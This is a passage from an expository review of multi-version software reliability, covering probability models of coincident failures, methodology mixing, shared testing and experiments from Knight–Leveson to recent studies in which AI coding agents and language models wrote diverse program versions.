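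A manager who looked only for the lowest correlation between methodologies would choose the wrong pair. Independent failures would give AD an expected pfd of 0.05 × 0.455 = 0.02275. AD's expected pfd is far lower than that, so its covariance is strongly negative, but AD is still a worse choice than AA.

However, the second methodology can be much worse than the first without making the pair less reliable than AA. With D's difficulty on class 1 kept at 0.01, AD is more reliable than AA as long as D's difficulty on class 2 is below 0.73. At 0.73, a single D version fails more than seven times as often as a single A version. A pair can also benefit from using two methodologies that are each worse than A and B. If one had difficulties of 0.12 and 0 on the two classes, and the other had 0 and 0.12, versions from either would have an expected pfd of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for A and B, but a pair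 with one version from each would never fail.

So even if A is known to be the best single methodology, the best pair could be AA, AB or a pair without A. To choose between them, Littlewood and Strigini suggest separating necessary weaknesses from unnecessary ones. A weakness is unnecessary if the manager can remove it without losing the strength that made the methodology worth including.

Their example concerns two programming languages, Pascal and C. Pascal has strict type checking, which rejects many operations on the wrong kind of data before the program runs, while C does not. Adding a checking tool to C would make the two versions less different, but it would probably also make the C version more reliable. If strict checking helps throughout, the tool is worth having. But if strict checking makes certain routines for complex data much harder to write, and only a few demands use those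 routines, the Pascal team is at a disadvantage on those demands and the pair depends on the C version to handle them. Adding the tool could then make the pair less reliable, even if it made the C version more reliable on average.

Littlewood and Miller expect that removing unnecessary weaknesses will often leave a manager with no reason to think one methodology more reliable than the other. In that case, they advise mixing the two. The decision is hardest when one methodology is known to be less reliable and nobody knows where its strengths lie.

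Managers seldom have the information that these comparisons require. Littlewood and colleagues observe that people who know a method's strengths usually know which mistakes it helps to prevent. But the pfd depends on which demands those mistakes affect and how often those demands occur. A method may prevent many mistakes and hardly change the pfd if those mistakes affect only very rare demands.

### Sharing methodologies among several versions

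A protection system may have more than two channels. In a 1-out-of-n system, any one of n versions is enough to shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if all n versions fail on the same demand. If there are fewer methodologies than versions, some must be used more than once. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* proves that, all things being equal, the best design uses every methodology and spreads them as evenly as possible. For five versions and three methodologies A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC.

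The two-class example shows the effect with four versions:

| Versions | Expected pfd of the system |
|---|---|
| AAAA | 0.0000328 |
| AAAB | 0.0000037 |
| AABB | 0.0000008 |

The condition "all things being equal" is important, and the case of AABBC shows one way to make it exact. On any demand, AABBC fails with probability θA²θB²θC, AAABC with probability θA³θBθC, and ABBBC with probability θAθB³θC. Dividing out the common factor θAθBθC leaves θAθB, θA² and θB² respectively. Since θAθB is never more than the average of θA² and θB², the expected pfd of AABBC is never higher than the average of the expected pfds of AAABC and ABBBC. If those two have the same expected pfd, AABBC is therefore at least as good as either.

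For any number of versions, a sufficient condition is therefore that swapping the roles of two methodologies leaves the system's expected pfd unchanged. A and B meet this condition in the example because A is as good on each class as B is on the other. The condition is much stronger than requiring single versions to be equally reliable.

When it fails, spreading the methodologies evenly can make the system less reliable. With the weak methodology D from the earlier example, AAAD has an expected pfd of about 0.0000041 and AADD about 0.0000409, so moving from a three-to-one split to a two-to-two split raises the expected pfd about tenfold.

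Salako proves a related result that assumes only that the manager has no preference between methodologies. Suppose there are as many methodologies as versions. With three of each, there are 27 ways to assign methodologies to versions, and 6 of them use each methodology once. A system that uses each methodology once has an expected pfd no higher than the average over the 21 assignments that repeat at least one. A particular assignment that repeats a methodology may still be better, just as CC was better than AC.

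### Why majority votes can get worse

These results depend on the system failing only when every version fails. A majority vote among three versions fails when any two of them fail, and mixing methodologies can make that more likely.

Suppose that three classes of demand each make up 1% of use, and that every version handles the remaining 97% correctly. Versions developed under methodology P always fail on classes 1 and 2, those under Q on classes 2 and 3, and those under R on classes 1 and 3. Each version therefore has a pfd of 0.02.

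| System | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One P version | fails | fails | works | 0.02 |
| Three P versions, majority vote | fails | fails | works | 0.02 |
| P, Q and R, majority vote | fails | fails | fails | 0.03 |
| P, Q and R, any one is enough | works | works | works | 0 |

With three P versions, all the failures are on the same two classes, and the vote is correct on the third. With one version from each methodology, exactly two versions fail on each class, so the majority is wrong on all three. The same three versions would never fail as a 1-out-of-3 system, because one of them is correct on each class.

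What makes this result surprising is that mixing reduces the overlap between every pair of versions. Two P versions fail together on 2% of demands, while a P version and a Q version fail together on only 1%. The explanation lies in the formula for a majority vote. On a given demand, with difficulties θP, θQ and θR, the vote fails with probability

θPθQ + θPθR + θQθR − 2θPθQθR.

The first three terms count joint failures of two versions. The last term corrects for demands on which all three versions fail, which the first three terms count three times although the vote fails only once. For three P versions, the vote's average probability of failure over all demands is 3 × 0.02 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.02. For the mixed trio it is 3 × 0.01 − 0 = 0.03. Mixing halves the overlap between pairs, but it also spreads the failures so that all three versions never fail on the same demand. This doesn't help a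 majority vote, which fails when two versions are wrong even if the third is right.

Littlewood and colleagues mention that the order can be even more discouraging, with a mixed trio worse than three separately developed versions from one methodology, and those worse than three copies of a single version. The example produces this order if each methodology has a difficulty of 0.9 instead of 1 on its two bad classes. Three copies of one version then have an expected pfd of 0.018. Three separate versions from one methodology have 0.0194, because voting makes a likely failure even more likely. The mixed trio has 0.0243.

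The example depends on demands that cause most of a methodology's possible versions to fail. If the difficulty on the bad classes is below 0.75, the mixed trio is better. At 0.1, its expected pfd is 0.0003, compared with 0.00056 for three versions from one methodology. When difficulty is low on every demand, all three versions very rarely fail together, so the last term of the formula hardly matters. The vote's expected pfd is then close to the sum for the three pairs, and the inequality for pairs implies that the mixed trio does about as well as, or better than, the average of the three single-methodology trios.

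To rely on this, a manager would have to know that no demand is very hard under any of the methodologies, but the difficulty functions of a real project are unknown. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* reports that any simple rule for the best design of a 2-out-of-3 system seems to depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice.

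## Choosing methods when teams share influences and the better method is unknown

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models assume the teams work in complete isolation, but real teams usually share a specification, its corrections and some of the tests. Salako and Strigini extended the models to cover this sharing. It can make two versions fail together even more often than the earlier models predict, though a manager can sometimes arrange the work so that sharing makes them fail together less often.

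### Common influences

A *common influence* is an uncertain event or circumstance that affects the development of more than one version, such as an error in the specification, a change of deadline or the choice of test cases. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the specification will be ambiguous about a demand x. If the wording is clear, both teams handle x correctly. If it is ambiguous, each team independently has a 0.5 chance of misreading it.

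Before anyone has written the specification, each version has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of failing on x. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, because the specification has a 0.1 chance of being ambiguous, and if it is, both versions fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is ten times the 0.0025 obtained by multiplying the two versions' separate chances of failing.

In the earlier models, one version's failure was evidence about whether the other would fail only when the demand was unknown. Here it is evidence even when the demand is known to be x. If version A fails on x, the specification must have been ambiguous, so the chance that version B fails on x rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

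To put this generally, let I stand for all the common influences, and let θA(x, I) be the difficulty of x for team A once those influences have taken particular values. Given those values, the two teams' chances of failure multiply as before. Averaging over all the possible values gives

P(both fail on x) = θA(x)θB(x) + Cov[θA(x, I), θB(x, I)],

where θA(x) and θB(x) are the average difficulties. In the example, the covariance is 0.025 − 0.0025 = 0.0225. Averaging over demands as well gives

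expected pfd of a pair = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + average over demands of Cov[θA(x, I), θB(x, I)].

The first two terms are the Littlewood–Miller result, and common influences add the third. When both teams follow the same process, the covariance on each demand is a variance, so it cannot be negative. If such teams share an influence that changes their probability of failure, even the Eckhardt–Lee prediction is too optimistic.

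### Shared blind spots

Two teams can have the same blind spots without violating the independent sampling assumption. Programmers who attended similar schools and learned from the same textbooks may tend to overlook the same special case. Salako and Strigini represent this shared tendency as a high difficulty on the affected demands. If a demand x has a difficulty of 0.8 for both teams, both versions fail on it with probability 0.64. An assessor who already knows how hard people with this training find x learns nothing more about version B from seeing version A fail on x.

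The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) describes a case of separate developers making the same mistake. In 1990, a mathematician found that the program MACSYMA gave −4/3 instead of 4/3 for the integral from 0 to 1 of the square root of (x + 1/x − 2). Other people tried the problem on four more mathematics packages, and three gave the same wrong answer. Different groups had developed the packages separately, in different programming languages and different countries. The expression under the root is the square of √x − 1/√x, which is negative between 0 and 1, so anyone who cancels the square against the root without checking the sign will get −4/3.

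A shared culture becomes a common influence if the assessor is unsure what its blind spots are. If one version fails on an input x, that is evidence that people trained in that culture tend to get x wrong, so the assessor has reason to think the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

### Three theorems about which process to prefer

Salako and Strigini prove three theorems that compare ways of running a project for a 1-out-of-2 system. Each theorem shows that one process has an expected pfd no higher than another's, but does not give the size of the difference.

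The first theorem concerns two teams that follow the same process and share one or more mutually independent influences. Replacing a shared influence with two separate ones, drawn independently from the same distribution, never increases the expected pfd. Salako and Strigini call this *decoupling*. In the example, decoupling would mean giving each team its own specification, with an independent 0.1 chance of being ambiguous about x. The probability that both versions fail on x would then drop from 0.025 to 0.0025. The theorem holds only if everything else stays the same. It does not justify cancelling a shared round of testing, which also removes a common influence but leaves more faults in both versions.

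If the teams follow different processes, decoupling is still safe under the further condition that the covariance caused by the shared influence is zero or positive on every demand, whatever values the other influences take. A delivery deadline plausibly meets this condition, since more time should make every demand less difficult for both teams. However, it may be impossible to decouple the teams without changing anything else. For example, a manager could buy one version ready-made so that the deadline no longer affects it, but its developers would probably have worked quite differently from the team they replace.

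The third theorem extends the Littlewood–Miller argument for mixing methodologies to teams that share influences. If two A versions have the same expected pfd as two B versions, a pair with one of each is at least as good. The inequality behind the original argument holds for every demand and all values of the influences, so it also holds after averaging over both.

### Making one team's choice depend on the other's

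Decoupling makes matters worse when the covariance is negative, because it removes a dependence that was helping the teams. Salako and Strigini suggest that a manager could create this kind of dependence by letting the teams choose their own algorithms but requiring the choices to differ. Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, describes one way to do this, in which the manager waits for the first team to choose and then tells the second to use the alternative.

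Suppose a version that uses algorithm M fails on demand x with probability 0.2, and a version that uses algorithm N never fails on it. Each team is equally likely to prefer either algorithm. If the teams choose independently, each version has a 0.1 chance of failing on x, and both fail with probability 0.01. If the second team must use the algorithm the first did not choose, each version still has a 0.1 chance of failing, but only one of them uses M, so they never fail together on x. The covariance between their failures on x is then −0.01.

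The manager does not have to know which algorithm is weak on x, or even that x is a problem. But if M and N both fail on x with probability 0.2, following the rule has no benefit.

### Communication and the Boeing 777

Teams that never communicate can't alert each other to problems. But Strigini warns that if one team reports an ambiguity in the specification, the correction sent to both may spread the reporting team's view of the problem, including anything that team overlooked.

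A correction can be worth sending even if it makes the versions more alike. Suppose the specification is ambiguous, and the correction has a 0.1 chance of misleading both teams into the same mistake but otherwise leads both to handle x correctly. If one version fails on x, the other is then certain to fail too, whereas without the correction it would have a 0.5 chance of failing. But the correction lowers the probability that both fail from 0.25 to 0.1. It makes the pair more reliable on x as long as the chance of misleading both teams is below 0.25.

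Salako and Strigini have no general theorem for such cases, because the answer depends on the probabilities. Strigini thinks that finding out when a correction is worth sending would probably take more experiments than anyone could run.

Boeing rejected diverse software for the 777 to protect communication between software and system engineers. Its engineer Y. C. Yeh gave the reasons in *Design Considerations in Boeing 777 Fly-By-Wire Computers* (1998), as quoted by Bernd, a contributor to a pilots' forum. In Boeing's experience, errors most often came from basic requirements that were wrong or misinterpreted. Close contact reduces misinterpretation and lets software designers point out the software's limitations while the system engineers are still writing the requirements. Yeh also noted that independently developed programs in university experiments had contained similar errors.

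Bernd adds that Boeing first tried using three isolated coding teams, then abandoned the idea. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that Boeing dropped a "conservative development strategy" for the control system as it hurried to meet its delivery deadline, and that the final version of the key software arrived 11 months late. This may or may not be the same decision, so it is uncertain whether the schedule contributed to Boeing abandoning the isolated teams.

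The regulations gave Boeing little reason to keep the teams apart. According to the National Research Council, the aviation software guideline DO-178B did not require diverse software. The FAA considered the protection from diverse software usually impossible to measure, so it usually counted that protection only as an addition to the required level of assurance.

Salako and Strigini object that Boeing's argument leaves only two options, complete isolation or no diversity. Teams that communicate will produce more similar versions, but a pair of such versions may still be more reliable than either a single version or a pair from isolated teams. In the example of the misleading correction, the two versions always succeed or fail together on demand x, so the second version adds nothing there. It can still help on all the demands that the correction does not affect.

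Yeh's argument is strongest for errors in the requirements themselves, since a second coding team would implement the same wrong requirement. Strigini advises managers to identify the kinds of error that their other defences are likely to miss, and then choose differences that protect against them. Using different hardware is relatively cheap and helps protect against machine faults, but it gives almost no protection against a misunderstood requirement. To guard against misunderstandings, a manager might give the teams different ways of dividing up the problem, since psychologists have found that how a task is presented strongly affects how hard people find it.

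### Testing both versions

Tests pose a similar problem. A good set of tests, or *test suite*, removes faults from both versions, but using the same suite for both leaves them with the same untested demands. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) compares shared and separate suites. It assumes that testers notice every failure and programmers then remove its cause without adding new faults.

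Let ζ(x) be the probability that a version still fails on x after testing with a randomly chosen suite. If each version gets its own suite, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If two versions from the same process share a suite, the probability is

ζ(x)² + variance, between suites, of the chance that a tested version fails on x.

The shared suite is a common influence, and it raises the probability that both versions fail on x by the variance term. Suppose an untested version fails on x with probability 0.2, and that half of all possible suites would expose every fault that causes failures on x, while the other half would expose none.

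| Testing | One version fails on x | Both versions fail on x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| One suite, used on both versions | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A separate suite for each version | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Two suites, both used on both versions | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Shared testing halves the probability that both versions fail, and separate testing cuts it to a quarter. But this comparison leaves out the cost of writing a second suite. Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests are expensive to write and cheap to run, the project could run both suites on both versions. In this example, that makes each version better without changing the probability that both fail. Under their assumptions, it can never make the pair worse than separate testing would, because each version still undergoes every test it would have had separately. If tests are cheap to write but expensive to run, separate suites make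 more sense. When tests are expensive both to write and to run, the model gives no general answer.

If the teams use different methodologies, a covariance replaces the variance. This covariance could in principle be negative, which would make a shared suite both cheaper and better for the pair. Popov and Littlewood do not know what conditions would make it negative.

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, studies the same choice by counting faults instead of demands. Suppose programmers could make 100 different mistakes on a job, and each of two versions has a 0.1 chance of containing each mistake. On average, a version has 10 faults and shares one of them with the other version. Testing then removes 80% of the faults. If it catches the same 80 kinds of mistake in both versions, each version keeps 2 faults on average and the pair shares 0.2, so the shared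 proportion is still 10%. If it removes faults at random and independently from each version, each still keeps 2 on average, but the pair shares only 0.04, or 2%.

Popov and Littlewood's model gives the same pattern in the table above. If one version fails on x, the probability that the other also fails is 0.2 before testing, 0.2 after testing with a single shared suite, and 0.1 after separate testing. So shared testing can leave the versions as alike as they were, when separate testing would have made them less alike. Bishop finds that shared testing can even make them more alike if the tests catch rare mistakes first and leave the ones that many programmers make. He has only limited evidence about whether real tests do this.

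Bishop also estimates what the shared proportion, β, means for reliability. If shared faults cause failures about as often as other faults, and the faults that are not shared cause failures independently, then

pfd of a pair ≈ β × pfd + (1 − β)² × pfd².

For versions with a pfd of 0.001, a shared proportion of 10% gives the pair a pfd of about 0.0001, and 2% gives about 0.00002. These are averages, and Bishop warns that a smaller shared proportion may not lower the pair's pfd under every demand profile.

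*Back-to-back testing* runs both versions on the same demands and looks for differences between their outputs. It is convenient because nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, but it can miss the failures that matter most for a pair. In Popov and Littlewood's worst case, the two versions give the same wrong output whenever both fail, so the tester sees no difference. Testing then removes only the failures that the other version would have covered anyway. The pair therefore doesn't improve even though each version does, and after enough testing the pair is no more reliable than a single version.

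### When the manager does not know which method is better

If one method is better than the other, forcing diversity means using the worse method for one version. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) ask whether a manager who can't tell which method is better should still require one version from each or let the teams choose.

They compare the two policies by the chance of producing a faulty system, meaning one whose pfd is above zero. For some systems, this is closer to what people want to know than the expected pfd. US aviation guidance, for instance, says that catastrophic failures should not be expected during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. A system with no faults, or with faults so rare that they will probably never matter, would meet such a requirement.

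A 1-out-of-2 system can be faulty only if both its versions are. In the worst case, any two faulty versions fail together on at least one demand, so the pair is faulty whenever both versions are. If the versions are also developed independently, the chance of a faulty pair is the product of the two versions' chances of being faulty. For a 90% chance of a fault-free pair, each version then needs only a 68% chance of being fault-free.

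Let qA and qB be the probabilities that methods A and B produce a faulty version. Suppose that A is the better method, although the manager does not know this, and write qA = k × qB, with k between 0 and 1. If the manager requires one version from each method, the worst-case chance of a faulty pair is

qA × qB = k × qB².

If the teams choose separately and each picks A with probability α, a version is faulty with probability αqA + (1 − α)qB. The worst-case chance of a faulty pair is then

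(αqA + (1 − α)qB)² = qB² × (αk + 1 − α)².

Free choice is better when the second figure is lower than the first. Dividing both by qB² and taking square roots gives

αk + 1 − α < √k,

which rearranges to

α > (1 − √k) / (1 − k) = 1 / (1 + √k).

If A is ten times less likely than B to produce a faulty version, k is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.76. The teams must pick the better method more than 76% of the time for free choice to beat forced diversity. With qA = 0.05 and qB = 0.5, the worst cases are:

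| Policy | Worst-case chance of a faulty pair |
|---|---|
| Both teams use A | 0.0025 |
| Free choice, each team picks A 90% of the time | 0.009 |
| One version from each method | 0.025 |
| Free choice, each team picks A 70% of the time | 0.034 |
| Free choice, each team picks A 50% of the time | 0.076 |
| Both teams use B | 0.25 |

If each team picks A, the better method, 70% of the time, there is still a 9% chance that both will pick B. These B–B pairs account for about two-thirds of the 0.034 risk. Requiring one version from each method rules them out. This raises the risk by 0.0225 if both teams would otherwise have chosen A, but lowers it by 0.225 if both would have chosen B.

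The threshold rises as the gap between the methods grows. It is 59% if A is half as likely as B to produce a faulty version, and 91% if A is a hundredth as likely. If the teams are equally likely to pick either method, the worst case under forced diversity is never worse than the worst case under free choice.

The same formula applies to any limit on the pfd, if qA and qB are the chances that a version exceeds that limit. But k may change with the limit. One method might produce more fault-free programs and also more very bad ones, so which method is better could depend on the requirement.

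The calculation also assumes that the two developments are independent, which Popov and colleagues accept is believable only once the high-level requirements are fixed. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an error in the shared requirements that makes every pair faulty. The worst-case risk then rises from 0.025 to 0.074 under forced diversity, and from 0.076 to 0.12 under free choice with even odds. The threshold for α stays the same because the error affects both policies equally, but forced diversity now reduces the risk by about 40% instead of 67%.

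A better worst case does not guarantee a better result, because two faulty versions may never fail on the same demand. This possibility usually favours forced diversity if different methods lead to different faults, but it can also put forced diversity at a disadvantage. In one comparison of C and Pascal programs, the observed advantage of forced diversity was smaller than the worst-case figures implied.

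The decision is harder for a manager who has good evidence that A is better. Two A versions have a worst-case risk of qA², which is k times the risk for one version from each method. Mixing the methods is still safer if, among pairs in which both versions are faulty, the share that fail together on some demand is less than k times as large for A–B pairs as for A–A pairs. With k = 0.1, if half of the faulty A–A pairs fail together, mixing is safer only if fewer than one in twenty of the faulty A–B pairs do. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that predicts these shares, so a manager would need evidence from real programs.

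## What experiments with multiple program versions found

The probability models explain why versions tend to fail together, but they can't predict how often two versions will do so in a particular project. To measure this, researchers have run many versions of the same program on the same inputs. The versions have come from students, an online programming contest and, more recently, language models.

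### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from one specification, which the researchers had rewritten to remove ambiguities revealed by an earlier experiment. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

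Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong, although only one of these, the launch decision, was a true output. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of use.

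Six versions never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence. Their baseline assumed that every input was equally hard, so uneven difficulty alone could explain the extra joint failures.

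The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. They thought none of these shared faults came from a defect in the specification. Similar teaching at one university does not explain them either, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault affected versions from both universities.

Two of the shared mistakes had quite different effects. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made versions fail together on only eight inputs. In the other case, more than one student overlooked one of the two angles, 0 or 180 degrees, that three points on a straight line can form. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first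 failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

### Thirty times worse and 64 times better

Popov and colleagues used the published data to study 1-out-of-2 systems that paired one of nine Virginia versions with one of 18 Irvine versions, giving 162 pairs. The average probability of failure on demand was 7.02 × 10⁻⁴ for a single version and 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ for a pair. Virginia's versions averaged 4.33 × 10⁻⁴ and Irvine's 8.37 × 10⁻⁴, so if failures had been independent, the pairs would have averaged about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. The pairs' actual average was about 30 times higher than that, but 64 times lower than the average for a single version.

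The experiment refuted a claim about independence. Knight and Leveson said explicitly that their result did not mean that using several versions never works, although people who quote the first figure often conclude that diversity failed. Popov and colleagues add that independence is an arbitrary standard for a finished system. Two versions with a pfd of 0.000001 each could fail together 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the pair would still have a pfd of 0.00000000003.

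Concluding that diversity works and will make the next system 64 times better is just as misleading. Suppose better development made every version 100 times more reliable. If pairs stayed 30 times worse than they would be if their versions failed independently, their average pfd would fall to about 0.000000001. If they stayed 64 times better than a single version, it would fall only to about 0.0000001. Popov and colleagues know of no theory for predicting which ratio, if either, would stay the same.

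Both ratios also depend heavily on one student's program. Version 22 produced 51% of all the failures, and recalculating the averages without it gives the following:

| | All 27 versions | Without version 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pfd of a version | 0.000702 | 0.000358 |
| Average pfd of a cross-university pair | 0.0000109 | 0.0000109 |
| Pair compared with independence | 30 times worse | 79 times worse |
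| Pair compared with one version | 64 times better | 33 times better |

Version 22 failed often, but seldom on the inputs that made Virginia's versions fail. Removing it halves the average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a version but barely changes the reliability of the pairs.

The averages also hide large differences between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them, so the two together were no more reliable than version 8 alone. Most pairs did much better:

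| Observed correlation between failures | Pairs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 36 (22%) | The versions failed together at least once |
| Negative | 54 (33%) | Both versions failed, but never on the same input |
| None | 72 (44%) | At least one version never failed |

The 54 negative correlations do not show that a third of pairs fail together less often than independent versions would. For each of those pairs, independent failures would have produced fewer than one joint failure in a million tests, so seeing none is unsurprising. Some of the positive correlations are equally weak. Versions 3 and 12 failed together once, and the expected number under independence was 0.98. Popov and colleagues warn that even a million tests are too few to classify pairs of fairly reliable versions.

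The benefit also depends on how long the system will run. On a single demand, a randomly chosen pair was 64 times less likely to fail than a randomly chosen version. Over 10,000 demands, it was 10 times less likely to fail at least once. Over an unlimited period, it was only 3.5 times less likely, because 78% of the versions had some fault that the tests exposed, and so would fail eventually, while 22% of the pairs ever failed together.

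Littlewood and colleagues report that the 2-out-of-3 majority-voting systems that Knight and Leveson could form from the 27 versions were on average about ten times more reliable than single versions, though some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

The experiment used only short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, that students wrote for a single problem. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other applications, but they noted that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Littlewood and colleagues also cite an experiment in which professionals built a two-version system to commercial standards. The second version took over when a check rejected the first one's output, which prevented about 70% of the failures that the first version would have caused alone. Every controlled experiment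 that Littlewood and colleagues knew of found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions.

### Measuring the correlation between two methods

Littlewood and Miller used the Knight–Leveson data to estimate the correlation between two difficulty functions and found that it was positive. If each university counts as a methodology, the averages for the two universities also give a positive covariance of 0.0000109 − 0.00000036, or about 0.0000105.

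They also computed the negative correlation mentioned earlier, from data in an error-seeding experiment by Knight and Ammann. *Error seeding* means putting faults into a program on purpose, so the result gives no reason to expect a negative correlation when two teams write software in the ordinary way.

The estimate required 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. If one program from each method never fail together, the methods may have different weaknesses, or the result may be luck in which two programs were chosen. Telling which is true requires a sample of programs from each method.

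### Thousands of contest programs

Much larger samples have come from Online Judge, a programming contest website. People all over the world send it programs, and it automatically tells them whether the answers are right. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) drew on more than 2.5 million of these programs, written for over 1,500 problems. For most of the problems he studied, van der Meulen ran each program on 2,500 or 10,000 demands and recorded where it failed. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used 36,123 programs for one problem, whereas earlier experiments had at most several dozen.

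With this many versions, researchers can measure a difficulty function directly, as the share of programs that fail on each demand. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen did so in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* (2004), using more than six thousand programs for one fairly simple problem. Many programs failed on exactly the same set of demands, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake. Even so, the difficulty function was fairly flat, meaning that no demands were much harder than the rest. A pair drawn from these programs would therefore be almost as reliable as a pair that failed independently, as the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts for a flat difficulty function.

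Van der Meulen found that unreliable programs failed almost independently. But for reliable programs, a second version reduced the probability of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100 on average, far less than independence would give.

Bishop's formula for shared faults, described in the previous section, produces the same pattern if two versions share 1% of their faults. Versions with a pfd of 0.1 would give a pair with a pfd of about 0.011, close to the 0.01 expected under independence. Versions with a pfd of 0.0001 would give a pair with a pfd of about 0.000001, which is 100 times better than one version but 100 times worse than independence would predict. By this formula, neither of the ratios from the Knight–Leveson data would hold over the whole range of reliability, but the improvement over a single version would level off as the versions became more reliable.

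The contest programs also allow a test of forced diversity, because people wrote them in different languages. In *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, Van der Meulen and Revilla compared pairs of programs in C, C++ and Pascal on three problems. Pairs that combined Pascal with C or C++ did as well as or better than other pairs. The choice of language made no difference when the programs were unreliable, because unreliable programs already failed almost independently. Van der Meulen's thesis concludes that mixing these languages brings a further but not very large gain.

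Popov and colleagues give figures for one of the three problems, Factovisors, in which a program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. Among pairs chosen regardless of language, 2.32% were faulty, meaning that the two programs failed together on at least one demand. Among pairs with one program in C and one in Pascal, 1.62% were faulty. Requiring different languages reduced the chance of a faulty pair by about 30%.

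A manager cannot assume that every enforced difference will help this much. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* examined several required differences, alone and in combination, in a large population of programs. Some combinations worked much better than leaving diversity to chance, but the gains depended heavily on the problem and on which differences were required. The paper rejects the rule that more diversity is always better.

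Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, object that the contest programs are too simple and that there are far too many versions to represent realistic practice. Van der Meulen also lists the lack of experimental control as a disadvantage of his approach. People choose which problems to attempt, and they can submit a corrected program after a wrong answer. The data are better suited to testing the probability models than to predicting how much a second version will help in a reactor.

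### The Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents

*Galápagos* (2024), a system by Ron and others, was an early attempt to produce versions with a language model. It rewrote an existing program in different ways. The rewritten programs had to behave exactly like the original, so they could protect against compiler bugs but would repeat any mistake in the original's logic. Later researchers asked models to write whole programs from a specification, which is closer to what separate human teams do.

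Ron and colleagues gave the Knight–Leveson specification to AI coding agents, which can write, run and correct programs. They used five agent systems with 23 models between them, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 48 versions that passed the initial tests, 27 never failed on the million inputs. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and the published counts show how much their failures overlapped:

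| Pairs of faulty versions | Failed on exactly the same inputs | Zero or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 65% | 12% |
| Different agent systems | 55% | 32% |
| Same language | 63% | 25% |
| Different languages | 55% | 27% |

Changing the agent system helped somewhat, and changing the language helped less. Even when the agents differed, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of all 210 pairs, 121 did, which is possible only if 16 of the 21 faulty versions all failed on the same inputs.

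Ron and colleagues trace most of the problems to two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. The smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller, for example when the points lie almost in a line. The agents made this mistake in all three languages. Changing the language did not prevent it because the mistake comes from misunderstanding the geometry.

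Joint failures were 155 times more common than independence predicts among the Pascal versions, 85 times among the Rust versions and 17 times among the Python versions, but only 3.7 times when all 48 versions were pooled. Much of this drop comes from a rise in the predicted number of joint failures, so it doesn't show that mixing languages helped a great deal. One very bad version accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures predicted for the whole pool. Pooling also creates many more pairs, which raises the predicted number, while the versions in each language mostly failed together on a similar number of inputs, about 420.

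The agents' versions averaged 387 failures per million inputs, compared with 702 for the students' versions. According to Shape of Code, this is not enough to conclude that the agents are better programmers than people. Later experiments with human programmers also found much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment, which suggests that the students were unusually error-prone.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

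Nogueira and colleagues separated the effects of the model, the language and the prompt on a wider range of problems. Their twelve models wrote programs in five languages. The prompts were a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. For groups of three programs, the researchers calculated how much of the improvement available under independence a majority vote actually delivered:

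| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models had by far the largest effect, and changing the prompt had almost none. The researchers assumed that every test is equally hard, which affects both columns, so the gap between them is better evidence than either figure alone. With five programs instead of three, the share was 24% for a single model and still 44% for a mixture of models.

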